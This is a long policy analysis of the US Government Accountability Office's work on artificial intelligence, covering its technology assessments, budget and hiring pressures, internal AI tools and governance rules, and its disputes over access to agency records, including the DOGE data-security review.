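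In its new plan, the GAO promises to assess both the use and the oversight of AI, but these audits mostly cover oversight. The IRS would be a good place to assess use. It operates 18 compliance and fraud systems and records which tax audits changed what someone owed. GAO auditors could compare those results with the models' scores. They would also need a random sample of returns with low scores, since the IRS seldom learns what it missed in returns it didn't examine.

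## Technology assessments for Congress

Audits of federal AI examine what agencies have already done. In the plan, the GAO also promises to help Congress "anticipate" developments in AI, so it has to study technology that agencies may not use yet or that only private companies control. It does this mainly through technology assessments, which are much broader than audits but rely heavily on experts' judgment and can take so long that the technology changes before the GAO publishes them.

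### How the GAO makes an assessment

Congress created a separate agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The GAO began a pilot assessment program in 2002 and made it permanent in 2008. The GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines an assessment as a thorough and balanced analysis of how a new technology affects society, the environment and the economy, including indirect and delayed effects.

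As in an audit, the team first sets the scope, perhaps narrowing the subject to one type of technology or one industry. It reads the existing research, interviews specialists and writes a plan, which the GAO expects it to revise as it learns more.

Outside experts play a larger part in technology assessments than in most audits. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, have helped the GAO find experts and hold meetings with them since 2001. A typical meeting includes people from universities, companies, agencies and nonprofits. The GAO team keeps consulting the experts as it works, and asks experts and the relevant agencies to comment on the draft.

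This review should catch technical mistakes, but the GAO allows the same experts to advise on a study and review it, so a blind spot they share could go unnoticed at both stages. Many of the people who know most about AI work for companies that sell it. The GAO tells its teams to weigh what outsiders say so that no one has undue influence, and its employees must certify every two weeks that they remain independent.

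Teams can add other kinds of evidence. For a 2019 assessment of irrigation, the GAO interviewed farmers and modeled water use in a sample watershed. For one on 5G wireless networks, it sent a questionnaire to 146 people and organizations with an interest in the subject.

### Policy options instead of recommendations

Auditors can recommend a change when an agency has fallen short of a standard, but a technology assessment often involves no such standard and no single responsible agency. The assessment team therefore chooses a policy objective, such as getting the most benefit from AI in patient care while limiting its problems, and lists different ways to pursue it. The objective must not favor one course of action from the start.

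These policy options may be for Congress, agencies, companies or standards bodies. The team can compare them on factors such as cost, legal implications, speed and possible side effects. It describes the advantages and drawbacks of each option but does not rank them overall or endorse any. Under GAO guidance, policy options are neither recommendations nor matters for congressional consideration.

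One option is to leave things as they are. Listing it gives lawmakers a baseline, since both a new rule and waiting may be expensive.

The GAO has good reason to offer policy options rather than recommendations in its technology assessments. Whether to accept slower innovation in return for more safety, for example, is a political choice, and an auditor that made it for Congress would soon lose the trust of one party. But policy options are easy to ignore because nobody in particular has to respond to them, whereas an agency that receives a recommendation normally has to say whether it agrees. The lack of a required response also makes it hard to tell whether an assessment had any effect.

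### The AI competitiveness framework

Four senators, two from each party, asked the GAO for a way to compare the United States with other countries in AI. The framework the GAO published on 21 May 2026 is a method for making assessments and contains no finding on whether the United States is ahead.

The GAO considers the United States competitive if it "performs as well as or better than other nations toward a specified outcome". The outcome can be economic, social or strategic, such as higher productivity, better health or more influence over global rules. The country could therefore be competitive for one purpose and not for another, and a claim that it is "winning the AI race" means little without a stated outcome.

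The framework sorts the factors that affect competitiveness into four groups, which the GAO calls pillars.

| Group | Factors it includes | A possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Research, software, hardware, data, digital infrastructure | Number of notable AI models |
| Human capital | Workforce, education, movement of skilled people | Job vacancies in AI |
| Governance | Laws, regulations and policies | Number of AI laws enacted |
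| Economy | Investment and financing, trade | Spending on research and development |

The GAO asked 57 experts which factors matter most for developing AI and for deploying it (putting it to practical use). They overwhelmingly chose research for development, followed by data, but their answers for deployment were more evenly spread. A country with few leading laboratories might still do well at deployment, and the GAO notes that countries with less outdated computer equipment could deploy AI faster.

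The framework has four steps: choose an outcome, choose indicators, analyze the data, and develop policy options. The GAO illustrates the steps with a hypothetical case in which one indicator is participation in organizations that set technical standards.

In the first step, policymakers want to help their country's companies export AI. The analysts decide to rank countries by their influence over global AI standards, because shared standards make AI systems easier to sell abroad.

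In the second step, the analysts read the literature, consult experts and conclude that international collaboration matters for this outcome. They choose participation in standards organizations as a "driver", an action or condition that helps produce the outcome. They also choose "signals", which show progress toward the outcome, such as the number of AI inventions with contributors from several countries. The distinction is useful later because a government can usually act on a driver more directly than on a signal.

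In the third step, the analysts find that membership of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is too coarse an indicator because it has three levels. Only full members vote on proposed standards. Correspondent members may observe meetings, and subscribers can only keep informed. The analysts therefore replace membership with level of participation. This still would not distinguish between the leading countries, since the United States and China are both full members. The analysts would need a finer measure, such as the number of ISO committees each country leads.

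The analysts then convert all the indicators to a common scale and combine them. This involves more judgment than readers can usually see in a published ranking. Suppose country A scores 0.9 for participation in standards bodies and 0.3 for AI patents, while country B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, B ranks higher, by 0.65 to 0.60. If participation counts for 60% of the total, A ranks higher, by 0.66 to 0.62. If the analysts require at least 0.4 on both indicators, A fails. The GAO advises analysts to test several methods to see whether the ranking holds, and to focus more on large gaps than on small ones.

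In the last step, the analysts develop policy options to address weak results. The country in the GAO's example does poorly on collaboration, so one option is a public-private partnership that gives resources to smaller companies and nonprofits. The analysts describe the partnership's benefits and its likely difficulties.

The ISO example is convincing because it shows how an obvious measure can mislead. The framework is less helpful for choosing among the dozens of indicators it collects from other organizations' work, including fixed telephone lines. It also tracks broad national trends rather than changes in particular companies' software or hardware. That could be a serious gap when a few companies build the most advanced models, because a single release could change a country's position.

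### AI and cybersecurity

*AI and Cybersecurity*, from November 2026, is a more typical technology assessment. The GAO found that AI has mostly enhanced familiar kinds of attack by making fraudulent messages more convincing and attacks faster, more precise and easier to scale. More recently, attackers have used AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human involvement.

Cybersecurity defenders have used some forms of AI for decades. Generative AI now helps them search large amounts of network data and find weaknesses in software before attackers do. But the AI tools are also new targets that organizations have to protect. Experts told the GAO about other obstacles, including cost, a shortage of AI skills, poor data, inconsistent regulation and too little information sharing.

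In a GAO example from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. AI made the attack easier, but basic precautions might well have stopped it.

The GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. Its examples of attacks come from industry reports. These sources are good evidence of what kinds of attack occur and what defenders struggle with, but much weaker evidence of how common such attacks are, since victims often keep quiet and security companies have products to sell.

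The GAO lists 16 policy options under four goals.

| Goal | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improve guidance and practice | 4 | Apply basic security measures better |
| Fill gaps in research | 3 | Expand environments for testing AI |
| Govern AI tools throughout their use | 7 | Require a person to approve consequential actions by AI |
| Strengthen the workforce | 2 | Keep up staff's skills in current methods |

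Some of these options depend on each other. One is to restrict unpredictable AI in important functions until someone certifies it. But the GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defense, so certification might have to wait until the research options produce better tests. Another is to keep simpler tools or manual procedures ready in case an AI system fails. That would work only if employees still knew how to use them, which is a good argument for the option on current skills.

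Requiring human approval for consequential actions could stop a defensive system from shutting down a hospital's network by mistake, but the delay could also give a fast attack time to spread. Much would depend on which actions counted as consequential.

The 16 options do not include leaving things as they are. The omission is understandable, because few people would defend the present state of cybersecurity. But some of the options would be expensive or slow defenders down, and lawmakers could judge them more easily against an estimate of what would happen if nobody acted.

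### Keeping up with AI

The GAO worked on the competitiveness framework for about 23 months, from June 2024 to May 2026. The project's entry in a European directory, EPTA's *Framework for Assessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Competitiveness*, gave 2025 as the end date, so the work probably took longer than planned. The delay did limited harm because a method for comparing countries becomes outdated more slowly than a comparison does. But analysts who use the framework will still need time to gather data and produce results.

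The cybersecurity assessment probably took longer than the six months implied by the start date EPTA gives. The GAO seems to number its projects roughly in the order they begin, and the assessment's number, 108458, is lower than that of a short paper on AI agents from fiscal year 2025, 108519. If the numbers are a reliable guide, the GAO had begun the assessment by September 2025 and took more than a year to finish it.

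In June 2026, while the GAO was still working on the assessment, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI able to overwhelm government and business cyber defenses was only months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). The GAO published its assessment five months later. Its evidence was fairly current, since one of its examples is also from June. The findings on weak passwords and missing skills will probably remain valid for years, but an account of what AI agents can do might need revision within months.

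In its handbook, the GAO lists the time needed to research, write and publish an assessment as a challenge, and suggests that teams try other designs and publish findings as they become available, in several products if necessary. In April 2019, the GAO (2019) planned separate methods and standards for technology assessments, so that teams would not have to rely on those for audits. The same plan promised new formats with "quick turnaround", according to the Benton Institute's *GAO Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Team*.

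The best-known of these formats is the Science & Tech Spotlight, a two-page introduction to a new technology, its opportunities and problems, and the policy questions it raises. The GAO published its Spotlight on AI agents more than a year before the cybersecurity assessment. The GAO can use a Spotlight to alert a committee to a subject in time for a hearing, but two pages leave little room to weigh evidence or compare policy options. Committees with narrower questions can ask the GAO for a briefing or a short analysis.

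The GAO also tries to start work earlier. Its August 2026 AI strategy lists "strategic foresight and horizon scanning" among the agency's strengths (GAO, 2026). Horizon scanning means looking systematically for early signs of change. It could save months if it led the GAO to find experts and gather reading before a request arrived. But nearly all of the GAO's work depends on requests and mandates, so early warning helps only if a committee acts on it or the GAO spends some of its limited discretionary time on the issue.

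The National Academies covered the same subject in a "rapid expert consultation", a quicker form of advice that offers another model. The GAO's summary describes gains for both attackers and defenders, while the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that advances will probably favor attackers in the near term. Lawmakers need that sort of judgment to decide how urgently to act, even if it later proves wrong. The National Academies also warn that AI's cybersecurity abilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them, so publishing faster would not by itself give Congress reliable measurements.

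For a subject like cybersecurity, the GAO could publish its experts' views on current capabilities soon after they meet, and the policy options once it has analyzed them. Its handbook already allows this. The early paper would need a clear date and a warning that the evidence was incomplete, but a committee could use it before the full assessment was finished.

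## AI specialists and AI tools inside the GAO

The GAO needs AI specialists to publish technology assessments faster, or to test agencies' AI instead of reading documents about it. It promises in the strategic plan to streamline their hiring, but it has been losing staff and hiring very few people. It hopes AI tools will make up for some of the shortage. It already uses a few of these tools, though it is still writing many of the rules for them.

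### A larger request for a smaller workforce

In April 2026, the GAO asked Congress for $860 million for fiscal year 2027, 5.9% more than it received for 2026. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told a Senate subcommittee that even this amount would support 3,210 full-time equivalents, 4.2% fewer than in 2026 and 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

The GAO needs more money for fewer people because its appropriation has stayed flat since 2024 while pay and health insurance costs have risen. It also expects its other income, from sources such as rent, audit fees and special funds for overseeing disaster spending, to fall from $91 million in 2026 to $50 million in 2027. Its total budget would therefore grow by less than 1%, while staff costs per full-time equivalent would grow by more than 5%, to roughly $233,000.

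By mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year, Congress had not passed a full-year budget for the GAO. According to Legis1, a stopgap measure holds the agency's funding at the 2026 level until 11 December. In May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 to give the GAO $611.9 million, about a quarter less than it has now (Bloomberg Government, *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill*, 2026). But Susan Collins, the Republican chair of Senate Appropriations, released a draft with the full $860 million (Heller, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, 2026).

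The GAO faced a similar budget fight a year earlier. In June 2025, a House subcommittee voted 6–4 along party lines for a bill that would have cut the GAO's budget by nearly half, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). That November, Senate appropriators kept the GAO's funding level in their draft, according to Roll Call's *GAO, Library of Congress avoid cuts in Legislative Branch bill* (2025). The Senate's position prevailed, and the GAO received $811.9 million.

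If Congress kept the GAO at that level throughout fiscal 2027 and the GAO took the whole shortfall from staff costs, it would lose roughly another 200 full-time equivalents. Under the House committee's bill it would lose more than 1,000, about a third of its workforce. A cut that deep looks unlikely, since Congress rejected one last year and Democrats, who have opposed these cuts, will control both chambers from January. A long stopgap is more plausible, since appropriators hope to finish some spending bills in December and leave the rest to the next Congress. During a stopgap, the GAO would find it hard to commit to new specialists without knowing its budget.

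### Few new recruits

The GAO hired 201 entry-level employees in fiscal year 2023, 88 in 2024 and fewer than 10 in 2025. In its performance plan, the GAO says it will now recruit mainly to replace people who leave its most essential posts, while keeping its intern program as a source of future staff. It had 196 interns in 2025. If money becomes available, the GAO could presumably hire some of them quickly, but few will have much experience building or testing AI.

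The GAO's new hire rate measures hires as a share of the number planned, so it does not show how many people the agency hired. In fiscal year 2025 the rate was 89%, the highest in six years, but the GAO hired only 48 people because it had planned so few hires. In fiscal year 2026 the rate fell to 64%, which means the GAO fell well short of its plan. It could reach its 80% target in 2027 simply by planning fewer hires.

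Experienced people are leaving too. At a House hearing in March 2026, Representative Rosa DeLauro said the GAO had lost almost 200 employees. More than 120 had accepted early retirement or a payment to leave, and about 45 more had applied, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. The share of staff the GAO retained fell from 96% in fiscal year 2025 to 93% in 2026, but stayed at 98% excluding retirements, so retirements explain most of the decline. Many more could follow, since the GAO projected that 36% of its senior executives and 20% of its supervisory analysts would be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal year 2026.

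The acting Comptroller General told the House hearing that the departures had hit the "Information Technology Group" particularly hard. That could mean the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, which audits other agencies, in which case the GAO would do fewer reviews of agencies' AI. It could also mean the office that runs the GAO's own computers, and losing technicians there would delay the tools that are supposed to help the remaining auditors. Jennifer Franks, a director on the audit team, told FedScoop that the GAO was upgrading its systems and introducing AI with fewer staff while still answering requests from Congress.

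### How long it takes to hire a specialist

*Time to Hire* (2026), an evaluation by the GAO's Office of Inspector General, provides the best baseline for judging the plan's promise of easier hiring. In fiscal year 2024, the GAO took an average of 105.4 days to fill an information technology post. Its target is 98 or 101 days, depending on who ranks the applicants. Executive branch agencies averaged 94.6 days for similar posts, against a goal of 80 days.

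As part of the legislative branch, the GAO does not have to follow the executive branch's guidance on hiring, so it can redesign its hiring process. Officials said the process takes longer because they use expert panels to review applications and sometimes hold several rounds of interviews. That is a reasonable way to recruit AI specialists, since a personnel officer may not be able to tell a strong candidate from a weak one. But the inspector general warned that good candidates may take other jobs while they wait.

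The real delay may be longer than 105 days. Personnel staff were supposed to count from their first meeting with the hiring manager, but they recorded the date those discussions ended. They had also left 20 of 66 recent hires out of the figures they gave to the GAO's leaders and reported progress against a different target. The inspector general put the 20 hires back into the averages but could not recover the missing start dates.

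The GAO agreed to review its hiring times regularly and settle on one target. It did not fully agree with two other recommendations, about which hires to count and how to record the start date, and argued that its figures should exclude some internal promotions. The inspector general pointed out that the GAO's calculations already included such promotions, then reworded both recommendations to let the GAO choose what to count as long as it was consistent.

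The 105-day average covers only 45 hires, some of which may have been promotions, and there is no separate figure for data scientists or AI engineers. It will still be a useful baseline if the GAO later publishes a comparable figure. But even much faster hiring won't fill posts the GAO can't afford. The inspector general noted that the GAO competes for the same people with other agencies and sometimes with private employers. A budget that requires the GAO to shrink leaves little room to offer them more money.

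### Who works on AI

Several teams share the GAO's AI work. The Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team studies new technology, the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team audits agencies' systems, and the Applied Research and Methods team sets the checks that auditors apply to data. Teams that cover subjects such as defense or health care may also encounter AI in their audits. Since 2023, an AI Community of Practice has brought together staff from across the GAO to share methods, hear outside experts and collaborate on audits of AI. An Innovation Lab builds and tests AI tools in a separate, secure computing environment.

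The 2027 budget request does not appear to move staff toward this work. Under its old strategic goals, the GAO counted science and technology as part of its work on national challenges, which also included fraud and the government's accounts. Staffing for that work would fall from 957 full-time equivalents to 916, a cut of 4.3%. Its work on domestic programs and on security would face almost identical cuts. The GAO could still be protecting its AI specialists within these totals, and it says it has given priority to science and technology expertise in its budgets for several years. But the request predates the new plan, so the fiscal 2028 request will be a better test.

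In June 2026, the GAO re-established the post of chief technology officer and widened its duties. The officer draws up the agency's long-term technology plans, evaluates new tools and encourages staff to experiment with them. These duties mostly concern the GAO's own technology, so the post does little to help the GAO audit other agencies' AI.

Training is probably the GAO's most realistic way to gain AI skills while it can hire so few people. Its Learning Center is developing mandatory and elective courses on policy and technical topics, and plans to update them as AI changes. The courses are meant to give every employee basic AI literacy, including how to audit agencies' AI. This should help a health care auditor recognize a poorly tested model and ask for the right records, but rerunning the test takes much more than a basic course.

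The GAO also has to determine which skills it lacks. In its August 2026 AI strategy, it says the chief technology officer and other senior officials will help identify its AI workforce needs. Five months earlier, it had criticized the IRS for not identifying its own. The GAO should finish this work before it streamlines hiring, because it may otherwise speed up the hiring of specialists whose skills don't match its needs.

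### Rules for the GAO's own AI

In its *AI Strategy* (2026), the GAO promises to hold itself to the same standards as the agencies it audits. The strategy has five "pillars", and the GAO rates its progress on each as foundational (exploratory and at an early stage), developing (more structured and consistent) or advanced.

| Pillar | GAO's rating of itself | Examples of unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
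| Governance | Developing | Procedures and templates for tracking AI spending |
| Mission-driven use | Developing | Fuller process for reviewing and piloting uses |
| Data and infrastructure | Foundational | Data quality standards, records of where data came from |
| Workforce | Developing | AI courses, assessment of the skills needed |
| Continuous monitoring | Developing | Ways to track costs and benefits, thresholds for judging uses |

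The GAO deserves some credit for rating no pillar as advanced. But it made these ratings before choosing any measures to base them on. It plans to choose those measures before it updates the strategy in 2027. The rating for monitoring looks generous. The GAO has yet to develop a way to track what its AI costs and achieves, so "foundational" would seem to fit better.

Employees or senior officials can suggest a new use of AI. The AI Council then considers whether the tool is ready, what return it might bring, how well it fits the GAO's mission, and whether to build or buy it. The chief technology officer and the chief scientist co-chair the council. Other members include the heads of information security, data and the Innovation Lab. If the use is broad, the GAO runs a pilot first. The council makes a recommendation to the Technology and Data governance board, which decides whether to approve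 the use and pay for it. The board answers to the Executive Committee, the GAO's top leadership group. Once a tool is in use, the council can recommend expanding, changing or ending it.

Narrower uses of an application that the board has already approved don't go through this whole process. The GAO relies instead on continuing quality checks, particularly during audits. This is sensible because the council met only four times in fiscal year 2025 and could not have reviewed every time an auditor asked a chatbot to summarize a document. But it also means the GAO will depend on individual teams to follow the rules for the most common uses of AI in audits.

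Under those rules, a person must review AI-generated content before it can inform an audit, auditors must be able to trace it to verifiable sources, and the GAO must disclose it. The strategy does not specify whether disclosure means telling the readers of a report or only recording it internally, and the GAO's web page on AI repeats the first two requirements but omits the third. Telling readers would help an agency that wants to challenge a finding, because if the agency knew that AI had sorted the evidence, it could ask what the software had left out.

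AI-generated text can also reach the public without anyone planning to use AI. In the web version of Brown's April testimony, a figure on AI at the GAO carries the description "Diagram" and the warning "AI-generated content may be incorrect". Office software evidently wrote the description, and nobody replaced it. The lapse is trivial, and the testimony predates the strategy, but a council that reviews proposed uses of AI would not have seen this one.

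The GAO is also still working on the security of its AI tools. The law requires it to protect agencies' information as carefully as the agencies must, and its files contain sensitive material from across the government. It has reported that cyberattacks on its network rose 30% and that attackers are using AI to make them more sophisticated. For commercial models, it plans to protect its data partly through standard contract terms, which it has not yet written.

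### Three tools and their checks

As of March 2026, the GAO listed ten uses of AI on its website. Five were in operation, three were prototypes and two were only ideas. The operational tools mostly sort and summarize text, such as public comments on proposed regulations or employees' answers to a survey.

One tool searches legislation for GAO mandates, summarizes them and flags possible duplicates. It combines a large language model with simpler methods, including searches for set patterns of words. The GAO received 133 mandates in fiscal year 2025, and they take priority over requests, so missing one would be serious. An employee can easily check a mandate the tool has found by reading the bill. To learn whether it misses any, the GAO would have to compare the tool's results with a list people had compiled separately.

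Another tool extracts information from large numbers of documents, such as PDF files, and puts it into tables for analysis. For example, auditors could use it to collect prices and dates from hundreds of contracts. They could check its output by comparing a random sample of entries with the original documents, and take a separate sample for scanned or handwritten pages. The GAO plans to add validation of AI-generated data to the reliability checks it uses in all its audits.

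The third, still a late-stage prototype in March, is a generative AI system for GAO staff. It draws on GAO reports, legislative documents and other trusted sources, which should make it more reliable for audit work than a general chatbot. In fiscal year 2025, the GAO chose metrics to check whether the system's answers are "grounded and relevant", meaning that the sources support them and they address the question. These are good tests, but an answer could pass both and still mislead. If an auditor asked whether an agency had fixed a problem, the system might accurately quote a 2023 report that the problem remained and miss a 2025 update showing that the agency had since fixed it.

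For each of the ten uses, the GAO's list gives only a name, a description, the expected benefits, the stage of development and the techniques involved. It omits the supplier and the training data, which executive agencies have to report, and any explanation of how the GAO checks the use. OMB's requirements don't apply to the GAO, and none of its tools seems likely to count as high-impact. But the GAO has promised to meet the standards it sets for others, so it could at least publish the suppliers and a summary of its test results.

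### The inspector general's criticism

In August 2026, the inspector general found that the GAO had mismanaged the records of an earlier technology project. According to GAO OIG's *Information Technology Modernization* (2026), the GAO paid a contractor about $1 million for a five-year plan, dated September 2021, to modernize its systems and move them to the cloud. The GAO expected the plan's 61 initiatives to cost about $29 million. Less than 18 months after completing the plan, it switched to a looser, continuing strategy without recording the decision.

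The plan was no longer in active use by the time new technology chiefs took over in February and May 2023. Because of staff turnover and the missing records, the senior executives now responsible for modernization did not fully know how the GAO had made the change. In July 2023, the GAO was still telling the public that the five-year plan "will result in improvements".

The GAO also could not easily work out what the initiatives had cost. It had tracked its spending, but recorded some smaller initiatives under larger projects without labeling them as part of the plan. One official said calculating the total now would cost more than it was worth.

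GAO officials said their predecessors may not have thought there was a decision to record, because the work had simply evolved. Most of the work did continue, and by May 2026 the GAO had completed 39 of the 61 initiatives and was working on another 14. But officials accepted that they could have documented the change better. The inspector general recommended that the GAO record significant decisions about technology projects and track the full cost of major ones. The GAO agreed to both recommendations and gave dates for completing the work.

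The finding shows that the GAO broke its own rules, though not that the modernization failed, because the inspector general judged it against the internal control standards that the GAO writes for the whole federal government. The Small Business Administration had lost track of its AI in much the same way, and the GAO had told it in May to write down its procedures. The finding also matters for the AI strategy, which depends on tracking the cost of each tool and recording why the GAO approved or dropped it. If the GAO manages its AI as it managed the modernization plan, its next chief technology officer may not be able to find out which tools worked.

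### Whether AI can replace the missing staff

Brown told senators that AI could make audits faster and free employees for "higher-order work", and that the GAO had to become more efficient because it would have fewer people. A simple calculation suggests that AI could make up for the smaller staff, depending on how much time auditors spend checking its work. To do as much work with 10.2% fewer staff than in 2024, the GAO has to cut the staff time each job takes by 10.2%. If auditors spend 30% of their time finding, reading and summarizing documents, and AI halves that, they save 15% of their total time, which is enough. But if they spend a third of the saved time checking the AI's work, the saving falls to 10%, just short of the 10.2% needed.

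The real figures could be better or worse, and the GAO can't yet provide them because it is still setting up ways to measure the benefits of using AI. Its overall results don't help much. It met its fiscal year 2026 target for financial benefits with a smaller workforce, but such benefits often come from recommendations it made years earlier, when it had more staff. A drop in the time comparable audits take would be better evidence. The acting Comptroller General warned the House that staff losses could make committees wait longer for the GAO to begin new work.

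AI cannot speed up every part of an audit. Auditors often have to wait for an agency to supply records or comment on a draft. In its strategy, the GAO rules out using AI as a substitute for site visits and other direct observation. The GAO would also have to pay for much of its new AI by saving elsewhere, because its budget request includes only $1.5 million more for infrastructure and direct support of audits combined.

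AI tools might help the GAO most with testing agencies' models, which it has hardly attempted. Auditors may need code that runs thousands of cases and compares the results for different groups. AI can write much of that code, which would let one specialist support several audits at once. A specialist would still have to choose the right cases and notice if the results made no sense. An audit team without one might produce a test that looks convincing but measures the wrong thing.

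The GAO has almost stopped hiring at entry level. AI tools can fill that gap fairly well in the short run, because searching and summarizing documents is the work they can most easily take over from junior analysts. But junior analysts also learn to judge evidence by reading it, and the GAO will need people with that judgment to supervise AI when today's managers have retired.

### An auditor that uses what it audits

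Using AI should make the GAO better at auditing it. An auditor who has caught the GAO's own system relying on an outdated report will know to ask how an agency handles the same problem, and one who has skimmed AI summaries under a deadline will be more skeptical when an agency says a person reviews every output. The GAO seems to recognize this, since its Community of Practice brings together employees who use AI in their audits and employees who audit agencies' AI.

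The same experience could make the GAO too lenient. Suppose its auditors found that human reviewers at a benefits agency rarely noticed the AI's mistakes. The GAO relies on human review too, so publishing the finding would invite questions about its own reports. It might also hesitate to criticize a model it had just spent two years introducing. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the GAO's incentives will change as it depends more on AI.

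Using AI is not in itself a conflict of interest for the GAO. No one would expect it to stop using computers in order to audit them impartially. It also already audits agencies with which it has closer ties than using the same chatbot. It leases part of its headquarters to other federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, and relies on their rent to support its budget.

The GAO's AI could make the same mistakes as the AI it is used to audit. If auditors used a language model to grade the answers of an agency's benefits chatbot, and both ran on the same underlying model, both might get the same benefit rules wrong. The auditors would then unknowingly report too low an error rate. They could reduce this risk by using a model from another supplier and by having people grade a random sample of answers without seeing the AI's verdicts. The GAO could also name the models it used in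 each report's methods section, so that readers could judge the risk.

The GAO's inspector general and outside reviewers can check whether the agency follows its own rules. Under the 2027 request, the inspector general's office would grow from 17 to 20 full-time equivalents while the rest of the GAO shrinks, so the office might have time to audit the AI Council. An international team periodically reviews the quality of the GAO's work. The latest review, which included a detailed examination of three performance audits, gave the GAO the highest possible rating. The next team could ask to examine at least one audit in which AI handled much of the evidence.

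## Access to records and the fate of recommendations

To test an agency's AI, the GAO needs evidence from that agency, and its audits change nothing unless someone acts on the recommendations. The GAO has a strong legal right to agency records, but several agencies have recently withheld them. Agencies carry out most GAO recommendations within five years, but they have been slower with those on AI.

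### The right to agency records

Under 31 U.S.C. 716, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, the GAO has a right of access to any agency records the Comptroller General needs for an audit. Agencies must also provide information about their duties, activities and finances. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the GAO can start a formal procedure.

| Step | What happens | Timing |
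|---|---|---|
| Request | The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, citing the legal authority and the reason | After a "reasonable time" without the record |
| Response | The agency head describes what the agency is withholding and why | Within 20 days |
| Report | The Comptroller General may report the refusal to Congress, the president, OMB's director, the attorney general and the agency head | Once the 20 days are over |
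| Lawsuit | The Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington | 20 days after the report |

The GAO could therefore sue about 40 days after its written request. If it won and the agency still refused to provide the records, the court could punish the refusal as contempt.

The GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another law specifically exempts from disclosure to the Comptroller General. It also cannot sue if the president or OMB's director certifies, within 20 days of the GAO's report, that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. This last restriction applies only to records that fall under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement. The president or director cannot delegate the decision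 and must explain it fully to Congress.

The GAO can sue to obtain records. Agencies must also answer its questions about their work, but the law does not provide for a suit over an unanswered question or a refused interview.

The outcome of a suit is also uncertain. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed the GAO's case for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General lacked standing to sue. In 2017 Congress amended section 716 to explicitly authorize the GAO to bring civil actions and to require courts to recognize that authority. The amendment should help, but standing is partly a constitutional question, which Congress cannot settle by itself.

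The Comptroller General decides whether to take each step, so if the Senate confirms Eric Ueland, he will decide whether to sue agencies in the administration he came from.

### The review of DOGE's access to agency systems

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025 and told agency heads to give it full access to their unclassified records and systems. Ranking members of several committees and five other Democrats asked the GAO whether DOGE teams had protected the data they could access. The GAO conducted its audit from March 2025 to September 2026 and published *DOGE* (2026) on 29 September.

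The review was about data security rather than AI, but the auditors needed some of the same records they would need to audit an AI system. They wanted to know who could use each system, what they could do in it, and whether they had completed the required training. The summary of the GAO's *DOGE* and Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) show that the six agencies provided very little of this information.

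| Agency | Information on access | Information on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Various levels of access to eight systems | Six team members had a privacy briefing, four finished security training |
| Department of Education | Two of six team members had access, level not given | Five of six signed the rules for using IT systems |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial | One background check under way, one from 2017 with no confirmed result |
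| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial | None |
| Small Business Administration (SBA) | None | None |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | None | None |

The first four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some containing personal information. The GAO could not determine whether team members could view or change that information, so it did not conclude either that DOGE had misused the data or that the data were safe.

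The auditors reached much firmer conclusions when they had better access. In April 2026, the GAO reported that the Treasury Department had given its DOGE team broad access to three payment systems without fully applying its own security and privacy controls. As a result, one team member had failed to secure information properly. The GAO made six recommendations, and Treasury's payments bureau had carried out none of them by September.

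The GAO also examined the National Labor Relations Board, where an employee had alleged that DOGE staff unlawfully entered its case systems in March 2025. The GAO found no evidence that they had used any of the board's systems between 16 April and 25 July, a period that begins after the month of the alleged intrusion. The Daily Herald reported that the GAO had limited the period to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general.

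The White House also withheld records. The GAO identified 206 people who had worked for or led DOGE from within the Executive Office of the President, but that office did not respond to requests for their training records and financial disclosures.

### The agencies' arguments and the GAO's replies

Two of the six agencies challenged the GAO's authority to investigate, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. NOAA's general counsel argued that no statute authorized the GAO to conduct an audit at a ranking member's request. The other agency was probably SBA, which had questioned whether such audits were appropriate, according to the GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

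The argument has some basis in the law. Section 717 requires the GAO to evaluate a federal program when a committee with jurisdiction requests it, and a ranking member is not a committee. But the same section directs the Comptroller General to evaluate programs on his or her own initiative, so the GAO can take up a ranking member's question if it considers the question worth answering. In its reply, the GAO said it had "ample statutory authority" to do the work and to obtain the information.

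From January, Democratic requests will come from committee chairs, so agencies will find it much harder to raise this objection to them. Republican ranking members will have more reason to want the GAO to win the argument.

The CFPB, the SEC and Education gave different reasons, citing pending litigation or the nature of the information. The GAO answered that neither reason reduced its right of access and that it had routinely obtained similar information from these agencies in earlier cybersecurity audits. The GAO must keep records as confidential as the agency that supplied them would, and its employees face the same penalties for leaks as that agency's employees.

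The GAO is right that section 716 has no general exception for lawsuits. The agencies' concern is still understandable, because the section does not authorize anyone to withhold information from Congress, and a lawmaker who obtained a record could make it public during a trial. An agency with that concern could ask to show auditors the most sensitive records on its own premises, but the concern would not justify withholding a training certificate.

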